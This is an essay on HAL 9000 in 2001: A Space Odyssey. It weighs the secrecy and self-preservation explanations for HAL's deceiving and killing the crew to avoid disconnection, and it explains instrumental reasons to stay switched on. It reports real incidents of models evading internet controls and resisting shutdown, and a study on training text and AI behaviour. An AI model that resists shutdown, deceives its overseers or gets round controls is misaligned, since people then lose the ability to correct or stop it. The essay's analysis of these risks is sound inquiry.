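In Clarke's novel, HAL's trouble starts with two instructions, which LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)* describes as a general duty to relay information accurately and a specific order to keep the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. HAL can't follow both while either man is awake and talking to him. He can't give up accuracy, because his makers built it into him, and he can't ignore the order. But neither instruction requires the crew to be alive. If they are dead, HAL has nobody to deceive and can complete the mission by himself. This reasoning is consistent, and HAL has no rule against killing strong enough to stop him from acting on it.

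The novel also treats HAL's mistakes as a symptom of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth", in a passage that Dennett and Stork quote. Clarke adds that HAL would have denied making the mistakes, like a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms.

Kubrick at least worked on a script that contained this explanation, and may have shared it. In the December 1965 draft, Bowman and Poole have heard a rumour about the mission and ask HAL whether it has any other purpose. He says it has none. After the killings, Simonson, an expert at mission control, explains that the order to lie clashed with HAL's "truth programming" and gradually made him neurotic. The final trigger was the threat of disconnection, which Simonson says must have seemed like death to HAL because he had never been unconscious. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience", Simonson says, though he admits that his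 theory is speculative. His speech is dated 13 December, about two weeks before shooting began, but Kubrick left it out of the finished film.

Conflicting orders would explain HAL's questions to Bowman. HAL already knows the answers, so he may be trying to find out what Bowman suspects, or hoping that he has guessed the truth. They may also explain why two identical computers disagree, since the one on Earth does not have to keep a secret from the people it lives with. Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, reads the AE-35 report as a deliberate diversion, made because HAL has said too much. The timing fits, but a genuine error under strain is more likely, because Bowman had just accepted an innocent explanation and a false alarm that he could easily check was a poor way to avoid suspicion.

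The deaths of the sleepers are harder to explain this way. In the draft, one of them is the mission commander, who already knows the secret and is due to tell the others. HAL has no need to lie to him, so killing him does nothing to resolve the conflict.

Clarke returned to the subject in his novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which was filmed without Kubrick as *2010* two years later. In the film, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, learns that the White House National Security Council had ordered the secrecy. "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie", he says, and because HAL did not know how, he became paranoid. This explanation moves the blame from HAL to the officials. Later events support Chandra's diagnosis. When the crew must leave HAL behind to be destroyed, Chandra tells him the truth, and HAL accepts it and helps them escape.

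*2010* is good evidence of what Clarke thought, but it does not settle what happened in Kubrick's film. Chandra's claim that HAL doesn't know how to lie is hard to reconcile with the earlier film, in which HAL lies to Bowman about Poole with no sign of difficulty.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay switched on

The self-preservation explanation assumes that HAL is telling the truth about why he refuses to open the doors. He might want to survive for his own sake, as people do, but the explanation does not require this.

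Suppose a computer's only goal is to complete a mission to Jupiter, and it chooses whatever makes success most likely. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if it stays on and 70 per cent if the crew disconnects it. It will therefore try to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to live. AI researchers call staying on an instrumental goal, meaning that the system pursues it for the sake of something else. The calculation involves no hatred of the crew or fear of death. The same reasoning works for almost any other goal, because a computer that is off can do nothing more to achieve it.

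A computer has no such reason to avoid disconnection if someone else would do the job equally well, or if its goals include letting people switch it off. A reason to avoid disconnection is also not enough to give HAL a reason to kill. HAL must also value four or five lives less than the improvement in the mission's chances, and see no gentler way to stay on.

In the December draft, HAL argues much as this imaginary computer would. Bowman and Poole want to hand the ship over to a computer on Earth and accept the communication delay. HAL later claims to be "so much more capable of carrying out this mission than you are", and tells Bowman that without HAL and contact with Earth the ship would be a derelict. When Bowman begins to revive the sleepers anyway, HAL opens the ship's doors to space and kills them. Their revival gives HAL a motive that the other explanations lack, since three more astronauts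 would be able to disconnect him.

Dennett considers how a lawyer might defend HAL by arguing that, if HAL believed disconnecting him would endanger the whole mission, he faced the same dilemma as a person who has devoted their life to it. Clarke's novel supports this reading, since HAL acts to protect himself "without rancor" and intends to continue the mission alone. But a person who killed three sleeping colleagues for the sake of a mission would have trouble convincing a jury, and HAL should too.

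Self-preservation explains HAL's early behavior least well. When he reports the fault in the AE-35 unit, nobody has suggested disconnecting him, so he has nothing to protect himself from.

### Can all three be true?

The explanations fit together quite well because they apply to different stages of the story. Secrecy puts HAL under strain, and he makes an error. He can't admit the error, the astronauts decide to disconnect him, and he kills to stop them. The December draft tells roughly this story.

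Clarke and Kubrick disagree about how HAL's breakdown starts. Clarke's explanation depends on HAL's orders to keep the mission's purpose secret, whereas in Kubrick's any mistake could start it. The film gives more support to the later stages, since HAL denies his error and says he will not allow himself to be disconnected. The only evidence that secrecy affects him is his questions to Bowman and the recording about the mission, which the plot needed anyway to explain the journey to Jupiter. Kubrick knew the conflicting-orders explanation, but he left out the speech that stated it and later gave Gelmis a different reason. He may have changed his mind about HAL, or he may have wanted less explanation, as he did throughout the film.

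### HAL's chess move

Some viewers have looked for an earlier sign of trouble in HAL's chess game with Poole, which comes before HAL questions Bowman. Abrams traces the game to a real one between Roesch and Willi Schlage in 1910, with HAL playing Schlage's black pieces. Near the end, HAL tells Poole that he has missed something and recites the final moves, starting with "Queen to Bishop 3". Poole looks at the board and resigns.

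HAL uses an older notation in which each player counts the rows from their own side. The queen's square is in the third row for White but the sixth for Black, so HAL, playing Black, should have said "queen to bishop six". The move is excellent. HAL assumes Poole will capture the queen. Poole could play something else, but he can only delay checkmate.

HAL's chess mistake may be a deliberate clue. Szczerbakiewicz, drawing on an article by Lawrence Ratna, reports that Kubrick originally planned to reveal HAL's illness partly through a chess error. Kubrick was also a strong player and was in the room when Douglas Rain recorded HAL's lines. But Szczerbakiewicz says Kubrick removed that error from the final cut, and any writer might make the remaining mistake by looking at the board from White's side. A scriptwriting slip is more likely. If the mistake is a clue, it slightly favours Clarke's explanation,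 because HAL would be going wrong before anyone had challenged his record.

Szczerbakiewicz's reason for the cut is less convincing. He says Kubrick feared losing IBM's financial support, and cites a letter as evidence that the company worried about a "psychotic computer". But in the surviving correspondence, it was Kubrick who used that phrase and expressed that worry.

### The most human character in the film

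Kubrick's explanation requires HAL to have emotions, but the self-preservation explanation does not. In the film's television interview, Amer says that HAL can reproduce most activities of the human brain, though some experts prefer the word "mimic". Bowman says that HAL acts as if he has genuine emotions because his programmers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

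Many critics find HAL more human than the astronauts. Poole looks bored while his parents sing to him on his birthday, whereas HAL takes an interest in Bowman's drawings. Filmsite suggests that the humans' emotions have passed into the computer. Abrams quotes the critic Michel Ciment, who called HAL the film's "only genuine character", and reports Michel Chion's observation that Kubrick gives point-of-view shots only to HAL. Szczerbakiewicz points out that the two men coolly plan to deactivate a computer that has been expressing emotions to them. Bowman shows anger and terror only after Poole's death.

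Gelmis asked Kubrick why the computer was more emotional than the people. Kubrick answered that if HAL had been human, everyone would have seen that he had the best part, since he takes all the initiatives and causes all the problems, while the astronauts react realistically to their situation. This is a fair reply to critics who thought the human characters were a failure, since astronauts might well be calm and a little dull. But it explains why HAL is interesting, not whether he can feel pain and pleasure, as Kubrick had claimed he could in his draft of February 1966.

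The most moving evidence that HAL has feelings comes when Bowman disconnects him. HAL demands to know what Bowman is doing, suggests he take a stress pill, and offers to help with the mission. Bowman hardly speaks, just as HAL said nothing while he killed the hibernating crew. HAL asks him to stop, then says that he is afraid, that his mind is going, and that he "can feel it". He soon reverts to the start of his life, introducing himself to an audience and offering to sing a song his instructor taught him. His voice slows and deepens as he sings "Daisy Bell".

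In 1961, researchers at Bell Labs in New Jersey programmed an IBM 704 to sing "Daisy Bell", the song HAL sings, and Clarke heard a demonstration when he visited. HAL's return to his childhood therefore also recalls the early days of talking machines. Few viewers can have known this, but the scene works without it. Scott Brave, who co-wrote a book about how people respond to computer voices, says that HAL suddenly seems almost alive and that viewers begin to sympathise with him.

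HAL's pleas are less emotional in the December draft, where he does not say that he is afraid. He protests that an "irreplaceable amount of time and effort" has gone into making him, recites the square root of pi, and warns that he will become childish and then nothing.

### Does "I'm afraid" mean fear?

Earlier in the film, HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors by saying "I'm afraid I can't do that". There, "I'm afraid" is only a polite formula. The words may express real fear when Bowman disconnects him, but HAL also has a motive for saying them. He wants Bowman to stop, and everything else he has tried has failed.

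Dennett distinguishes two things Bowman might mean when he says HAL is "programmed that way". HAL's makers may have given him emotional phrases to use at suitable moments. Or they may have given him internal states that affect the whole system, shifting his attention, changing his priorities and gradually fading, much as fear does in people. With such states, Dennett thinks, HAL would have something very like emotions, and it would be hard to say whether they were real. He adds that Antonio Damasio's experiments with brain-damaged people show how much practical thinking depends on emotion. This gives some support to Kubrick's idea that emotions could be a useful short cut for a computer.

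Thierry (2018), in *AI like HAL 9000 can never exist because real emotions aren’t programmable*, takes the opposite view. His objection is strong against a HAL who only repeats stock phrases, but it applies less clearly to a machine that learned its emotions. Clarke's HAL learns English during an "electronic childhood", and he could have learned emotions then too. That would not prove that his emotions were real, but the impossibility of programming emotions would no longer be enough to rule them out.

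A feeling that affected HAL's work as well as his speech would be better evidence. The AE-35 error might be an example. If the strain of keeping a secret caused it, something like distress was interfering with his judgement before he had any reason to ask for sympathy. But if the error was an ordinary mistake, and he killed only to protect the mission, his actions are not evidence of feeling.

If HAL does feel, Bowman has done something serious to him, though Dennett would call it assault, not murder. Bowman removes the memory units without smashing them, which leaves HAL in a coma from which someone could wake him, as Chandra does in *2010*. HAL may not have known that he could be woken.

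## Whether HAL is a good guide to real AI

In Clarke's novel, HAL begins work in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1997. The computer scientist David Stork marked the date with *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a book in which researchers compared HAL with the computers of their day. Stork later wrote that the film had led him into science and had deeply influenced him and most of his colleagues. The book examined how much of what HAL does a real machine could do. This matters for the later argument about AI's dangers because HAL is a poor warning if nothing like him is possible.

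### HAL's abilities, as scientists saw them in 1997

Chess was the easiest of HAL's abilities to match. Murray Campbell, who wrote the book's chapter on chess, had helped design IBM's Deep Blue. In 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. A few months after the book came out, it beat Kasparov in a six-game match. It was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a match, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*.

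Speech was harder. According to Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, Joseph Olive of Bell Labs thought synthetic voices were getting close to human ones, but they still lacked natural stress, rhythm and intonation, and the computer did not understand what it was saying. Speech-recognition programs then on sale recognised more than 60,000 words, but only if the speaker paused after each one, according to Garfinkel (1997) in the *Wired* article *Happy Birthday, HAL*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold one of these programs, predicted that by 2001 a computer would be able to transcribe a film's dialogue from its soundtrack.

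Clarke had not wanted HAL to read lips. He thought a picture of someone talking did not contain enough information for a computer to work out the words, by 2001 or ever. Garfinkel says Kubrick insisted on the scene for dramatic effect. Stork's own chapter gave the scene some support, reporting that speech-recognition programs made 10 to 50 per cent fewer errors when they could also see the speaker's mouth. HAL's task is harder, because he can't hear the two men in the pod. But researchers have since built programs that read lips from silent video, so Kubrick's scene proved a better forecast than Clarke's.

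Azriel Rosenfeld of the University of Maryland noted that computer vision programs could already recognise six facial expressions, including fear and disgust. HAL can do much more, such as tell which sleeping astronaut Bowman has sketched and notice that Bowman has left the ship without his helmet. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told Garfinkel that he could probably write a program to spot one particular helmet, but that recognising helmets in general was much harder.

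The contributors disagreed about how to get from narrow skills to general intelligence. Minsky complained that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", and thought a machine like HAL was between 4 and 400 years away. Roger Schank of Northwestern University was content with specialized programs. He believed a computer could already hold HAL's conversations within a limited subject by drawing on stored stories, though Garfinkel compared using Schank's systems to talking to a videodisc player. Douglas Lenat's team had spent more than 13 years typing common-sense facts, such as that the dead stay dead, into a program called Cyc. Cyc could work out that the planes are flying in "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich", but that Fred is flying if "planes" is replaced with "mountains". Lenat hoped it would be learning English by itself by about 2001.

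According to Kirkus Reviews, David Wilkins argued that programmers cannot prepare a computer for every eventuality and that no plan is ever sufficient. HAL has the same limitation, since he underestimates Bowman's chances of getting through the emergency airlock without a helmet. Rosalind Picard of MIT, who wrote about emotion, distinguished computers that detect a user's feelings from those that have their own. She told First Monday, an online journal, that people felt like dummies when machines ignored their frustration. Hubbard concluded from her chapter that AI without some emotional intelligence seemed unlikely, which is close to what Kubrick had told Kloman in 1968.

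Most of these verdicts are now out of date. Computers transcribe continuous speech, talk in natural voices, recognise everyday objects and converse on almost any subject, and AI agents plan and carry out long tasks. Computers can also detect and imitate emotion, though nobody has shown that they feel any. In the talk *Science on Screen*, the Cornell computer scientist Dean (2026) says voice assistants arrived about one decade after the real 2001 and autonomous vehicles about two. Dean attributes the delay to scale. The main ideas existed before Kubrick made his film, including Claude Shannon's discovery that a machine can model language by predicting the next letter or word, without understanding it. But engineers needed decades to get enough computing power, memory and data. Lenat's approach turned out to be unnecessary for conversation, because language models learned a great deal of common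 sense from ordinary text.

### A film without bugs

For the same book, Stork (1996) interviewed the physicist Stephen Wolfram, creator of the mathematics program Mathematica. Wolfram thought Kubrick and Clarke had underestimated software. A general-purpose computer can do the work of many separate devices once someone writes the programs. But in the film, the shuttle has rows of buttons below its screens instead of menus, the scientists look at printed photographs, and the Discovery's crew use clipboards. Wolfram did not blame Kubrick and Clarke, since people were still underestimating software in 1996.

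He also noticed that the film leaves out software bugs. When HAL says there has never been a computer error in the 9000 series, nobody considers that a program might behave in ways its programmers never foresaw while the hardware works perfectly. This is a serious gap in the film as a guide to AI, because developers train modern systems and often learn what a system will do only by testing it. The possibility of a bug also makes it less absurd for HAL to blame "human error", since he would be right if a bug caused the fault.

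Wolfram thought HAL had not been built on time because nobody had yet had the key idea, not because hardware was too slow. He thought researchers had wasted years imitating elaborate features of human thought. He considered the simple neural networks of the 1950s a sensible start that had probably failed because computers had too little memory. Today's chatbots run on descendants of those networks, so he was right to take them seriously, but hardware mattered more than he expected.

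### Could HAL be blamed?

In a chapter that he and Stork reprint, Dennett asks whether HAL could have the guilty mind, or *mens rea*, that the law requires for murder. A purpose or belief can be enough, even if the killer feels nothing, so neither HAL's calm nor doubt about whether he has emotions is a defence.

Dennett thought Deep Blue already had simple beliefs and desires, in the sense that people could explain and predict its moves by assuming it had them. But it could not think about its own beliefs, an ability Dennett considered necessary for moral responsibility. HAL seems to have this ability. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like the AE-35 fault, and that he can't get rid of his suspicions about the mission. The same ability lets him deceive others and himself.

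Dennett then considered what might excuse HAL. If the stress of the mission had upset whatever HAL has in place of emotions, a court could find diminished responsibility, as it might for a person. HAL's training could also have worked like brainwashing and left him unable to respond to reasons, though Dennett found no sign of this except HAL's mistake. Either excuse would shift at least some of the blame to the people who built him and gave him his orders. Introducing the chapter in 2020, Stork expected that for quite some time the guilty mind in such cases would belong to a person using AI.

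Dennett also bet that a machine like HAL would first have to learn about the world through a body, as researchers at MIT hoped their humanoid robot Cog would. Language models learned to converse without a body, but their fluency does not show whether they understand enough about human life to be responsible for anything.

### HAL in the news

Journalists were already using HAL's lines as headlines when the book appeared, as in Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996). Garfinkel ended his article by advising people not to threaten to turn off a thinking computer. The line about the pod bay doors has been even more popular. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) describes HAL's calm refusal as a shock for audiences in 1968, because malevolent robots had previously relied more on strength than intelligence. Chung's column for an Iowa newspaper, *Open the pod bay doors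 HAL* (2024), also played on the subtitle of *Dr. Strangelove* with "How I learned to stop worrying and love AI".

HAL appeared often in 2026. In July, *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (Greenbaum, 2026) used a close-up of the red eye and called HAL arguably the most famous AI in fiction. Later that month the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) published an Associated Press list of eight films about AI. *The Terminator* was first on the list, but the picture above it was a still from *2001*. In September the satirical Daily Squib's *Message From AI* (2026) had an AI tell humans that it was pretty safe and they were not. The picture's file is named "hal-ai-is-not-dangerous".

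Some of these writers first met HAL as children. In *Hurtling into the unknown as science fiction becomes fact*, Naidoo (2026) recalls seeing the film at ten and being so frightened that she wet the bed. *HAL Revisited*, a column in The American, describes a similarly traumatic memory and connects it with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that some AI systems may soon elude human control. A childhood fright helps explain why people think of HAL when they read about AI, but it is not evidence about how real AI behaves. The comparison can also be loose. According to the summary of Greenbaum's article, nothing like HAL's rebellion can happen yet, but the article itself says some AIs have begun to act like HAL.

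### The case for HAL as a warning

People who think HAL teaches the right lesson often compare him with Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war when humans try to switch it off. Rojas (2026) argues in *Forget Skynet*, an essay for Den of Geek, that Skynet encourages people to imagine AI as an enemy. He thinks a more realistic danger is a capable system whose goal differs from what people wanted. Someone who asks a human driver to get to the airport as quickly as possible does not have to rule out stealing a car or running anyone over. A machine might need to be told, and nobody could list every unacceptable way to get there.

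Rojas recognises that HAL's case is different because HAL's instructions are contradictory rather than vague. He takes this from the speech in the early screenplay that Kubrick left out of the film, so the HAL he describes is closer to Clarke's than to the one on screen. The lesson could still be correct if real systems behave similarly.

Rojas's main example is an incident in July 2026. During an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI named persistence as one of the causes. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others took increasing risks to complete them. The incident is good evidence that a system can do harm without malice or a breakdown. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with HAL, because Rojas attributes HAL's behaviour to conflicting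 orders, whereas these models seem to have pursued one goal too hard.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) contrasts HAL's obedience with Skynet's rebellion and argues that obedience may be more dangerous. Its real examples include trading algorithms that set off a market crash and YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy and misinformation because these kept people watching. HAL is an odd example of obedience, since he lies to Bowman and refuses a direct order. But he may be obeying mission control instead. In Clarke's novel he has orders to continue the mission alone in an emergency, though the film mentions no such orders. Greenbaum points out that nobody tells HAL to value human life less than the mission, whereas the android in *Alien* has explicit instructions to sacrifice the crew if necessary. HAL decides for himself that the mission matters more, which fits Brookings'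 worry about badly specified goals better than its claim that he simply obeys.

The journalist Michael Fumento takes a similar view in *AI's HAL 9000 Problem and What It Portends for the Future* (RealClearMarkets, 2026). He says of the crew that HAL "optimized them out". He compares such a system to a delivery robot that looks both ways before crossing a road because being hit by a truck would stop it from delivering the coffee, not because it fears death.

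Szczerbakiewicz defends HAL for different reasons. He objects to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh treating HAL as a prime example of the Western fear of superintelligent machines, because he thinks HAL's killings look more like a malfunction than a mutiny. He believes Kubrick was far more ambivalent about AI than the tradition from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. This lesson differs slightly from Rojas's. If HAL malfunctioned, engineers should try to build more reliable machines, but a perfectly reliable machine could still pursue a badly chosen goal.

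Szczerbakiewicz begins with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and may protect itself only if that breaks neither of the first two rules. HAL puts his own survival and the mission ahead of the crew. Asimov's ranking would have saved the crew, but Szczerbakiewicz notes that Asimov came to doubt how much such rules could control. Szczerbakiewicz thinks HAL's most dangerous trait is his eloquence, which HAL uses on himself as well as on others. This seems especially relevant to chatbots, since they act mainly through language. Williams (2025), in *If AI attempts to take over world*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to become increasingly good at persuasion. Bowman protects himself by hardly answering HAL, which is difficult for people who use a chatbot because they want to talk to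 it.

### One machine, with an off switch

The opposing view is that HAL makes the problem look too simple. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion essay of 22 November, warns that today's advanced models may be harder to shut down than HAL. Once Bowman gets back into the ship, he only has to reach one room and remove some memory units. A commercial AI model runs in many data centres at once, and Williams thinks a physical kill switch can no longer stop AI. Brookings adds that AI capabilities can spread around the world in seconds, across countries with different laws.

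TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) and a January 2026 RealClearMarkets report described tests in which some models acted to avoid being shut down. Dev Nag, the founder of an AI company, went further, telling Williams that building in shutdown mechanisms teaches systems how to resist them, much as a virus mutates against a vaccine. The comparison assumes that something favours the systems that resist. Training might favour them by accident, but it could also reward a system for letting people switch it off.

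The company that runs a model can still stop its own servers. That would be harder if hospitals and businesses depended on them, and the company could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded. *给AI装上“关机键”没那么简单* (2026), a Chinese article from 新浪网 whose title means "Giving AI an off button is not so simple", reports that by October 2026 American policymakers were pushing for AI companies to be able to shut down their entire systems. Shutting down HAL is also hard in the film, where four people die before Bowman reaches the memory units.

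In the film, the astronauts learn that HAL may be wrong when his twin on Earth disagrees with him. This is a less obvious problem with the comparison, because copies of a real model share the same training and are likely to share many of the same faults. Agreement between them would therefore give little reassurance that they were right.

HAL may also mislead people about whether AI is conscious. Most experts do not think current chatbots are sentient, and the linguist Emily Bender told National Geographic, "There's no 'I' inside of this". A Brookings essay that uses HAL as its main example argues that someone who expects a dangerous AI to be conscious might overlook a harmful one that isn't. Other critics think talk of rogue machines distracts from harms that AI companies already cause, such as surveillance and biased decisions.

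HAL's neurosis is probably the most misleading thing about him. Kubrick's and Clarke's explanations both suggest that a healthy HAL would have been safe. But if he acted to preserve himself, he could have been dangerous without malfunctioning. The self-preservation explanation makes HAL a much better guide to the current worry about AI than the view that he went mad.

Kubrick's question about what consideration machines deserve has become a policy dispute. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty to its models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems do not suffer and that teaching them that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

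### Can stories about HAL make AI worse?

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, which presumably includes many discussions of HAL. A model could learn from these discussions that an AI facing disconnection is supposed to resist. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. Models chose harmful or disobedient actions more often in tests when they were trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

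The experiment suggests that what people write about AI can affect how AI behaves. That would include fiction, serious warnings, and essays that use HAL to explain why a computer might refuse to be switched off. But the experiment does not measure the influence of *2001* or any other film, because the added documents were synthetic and the models were small by current standards.
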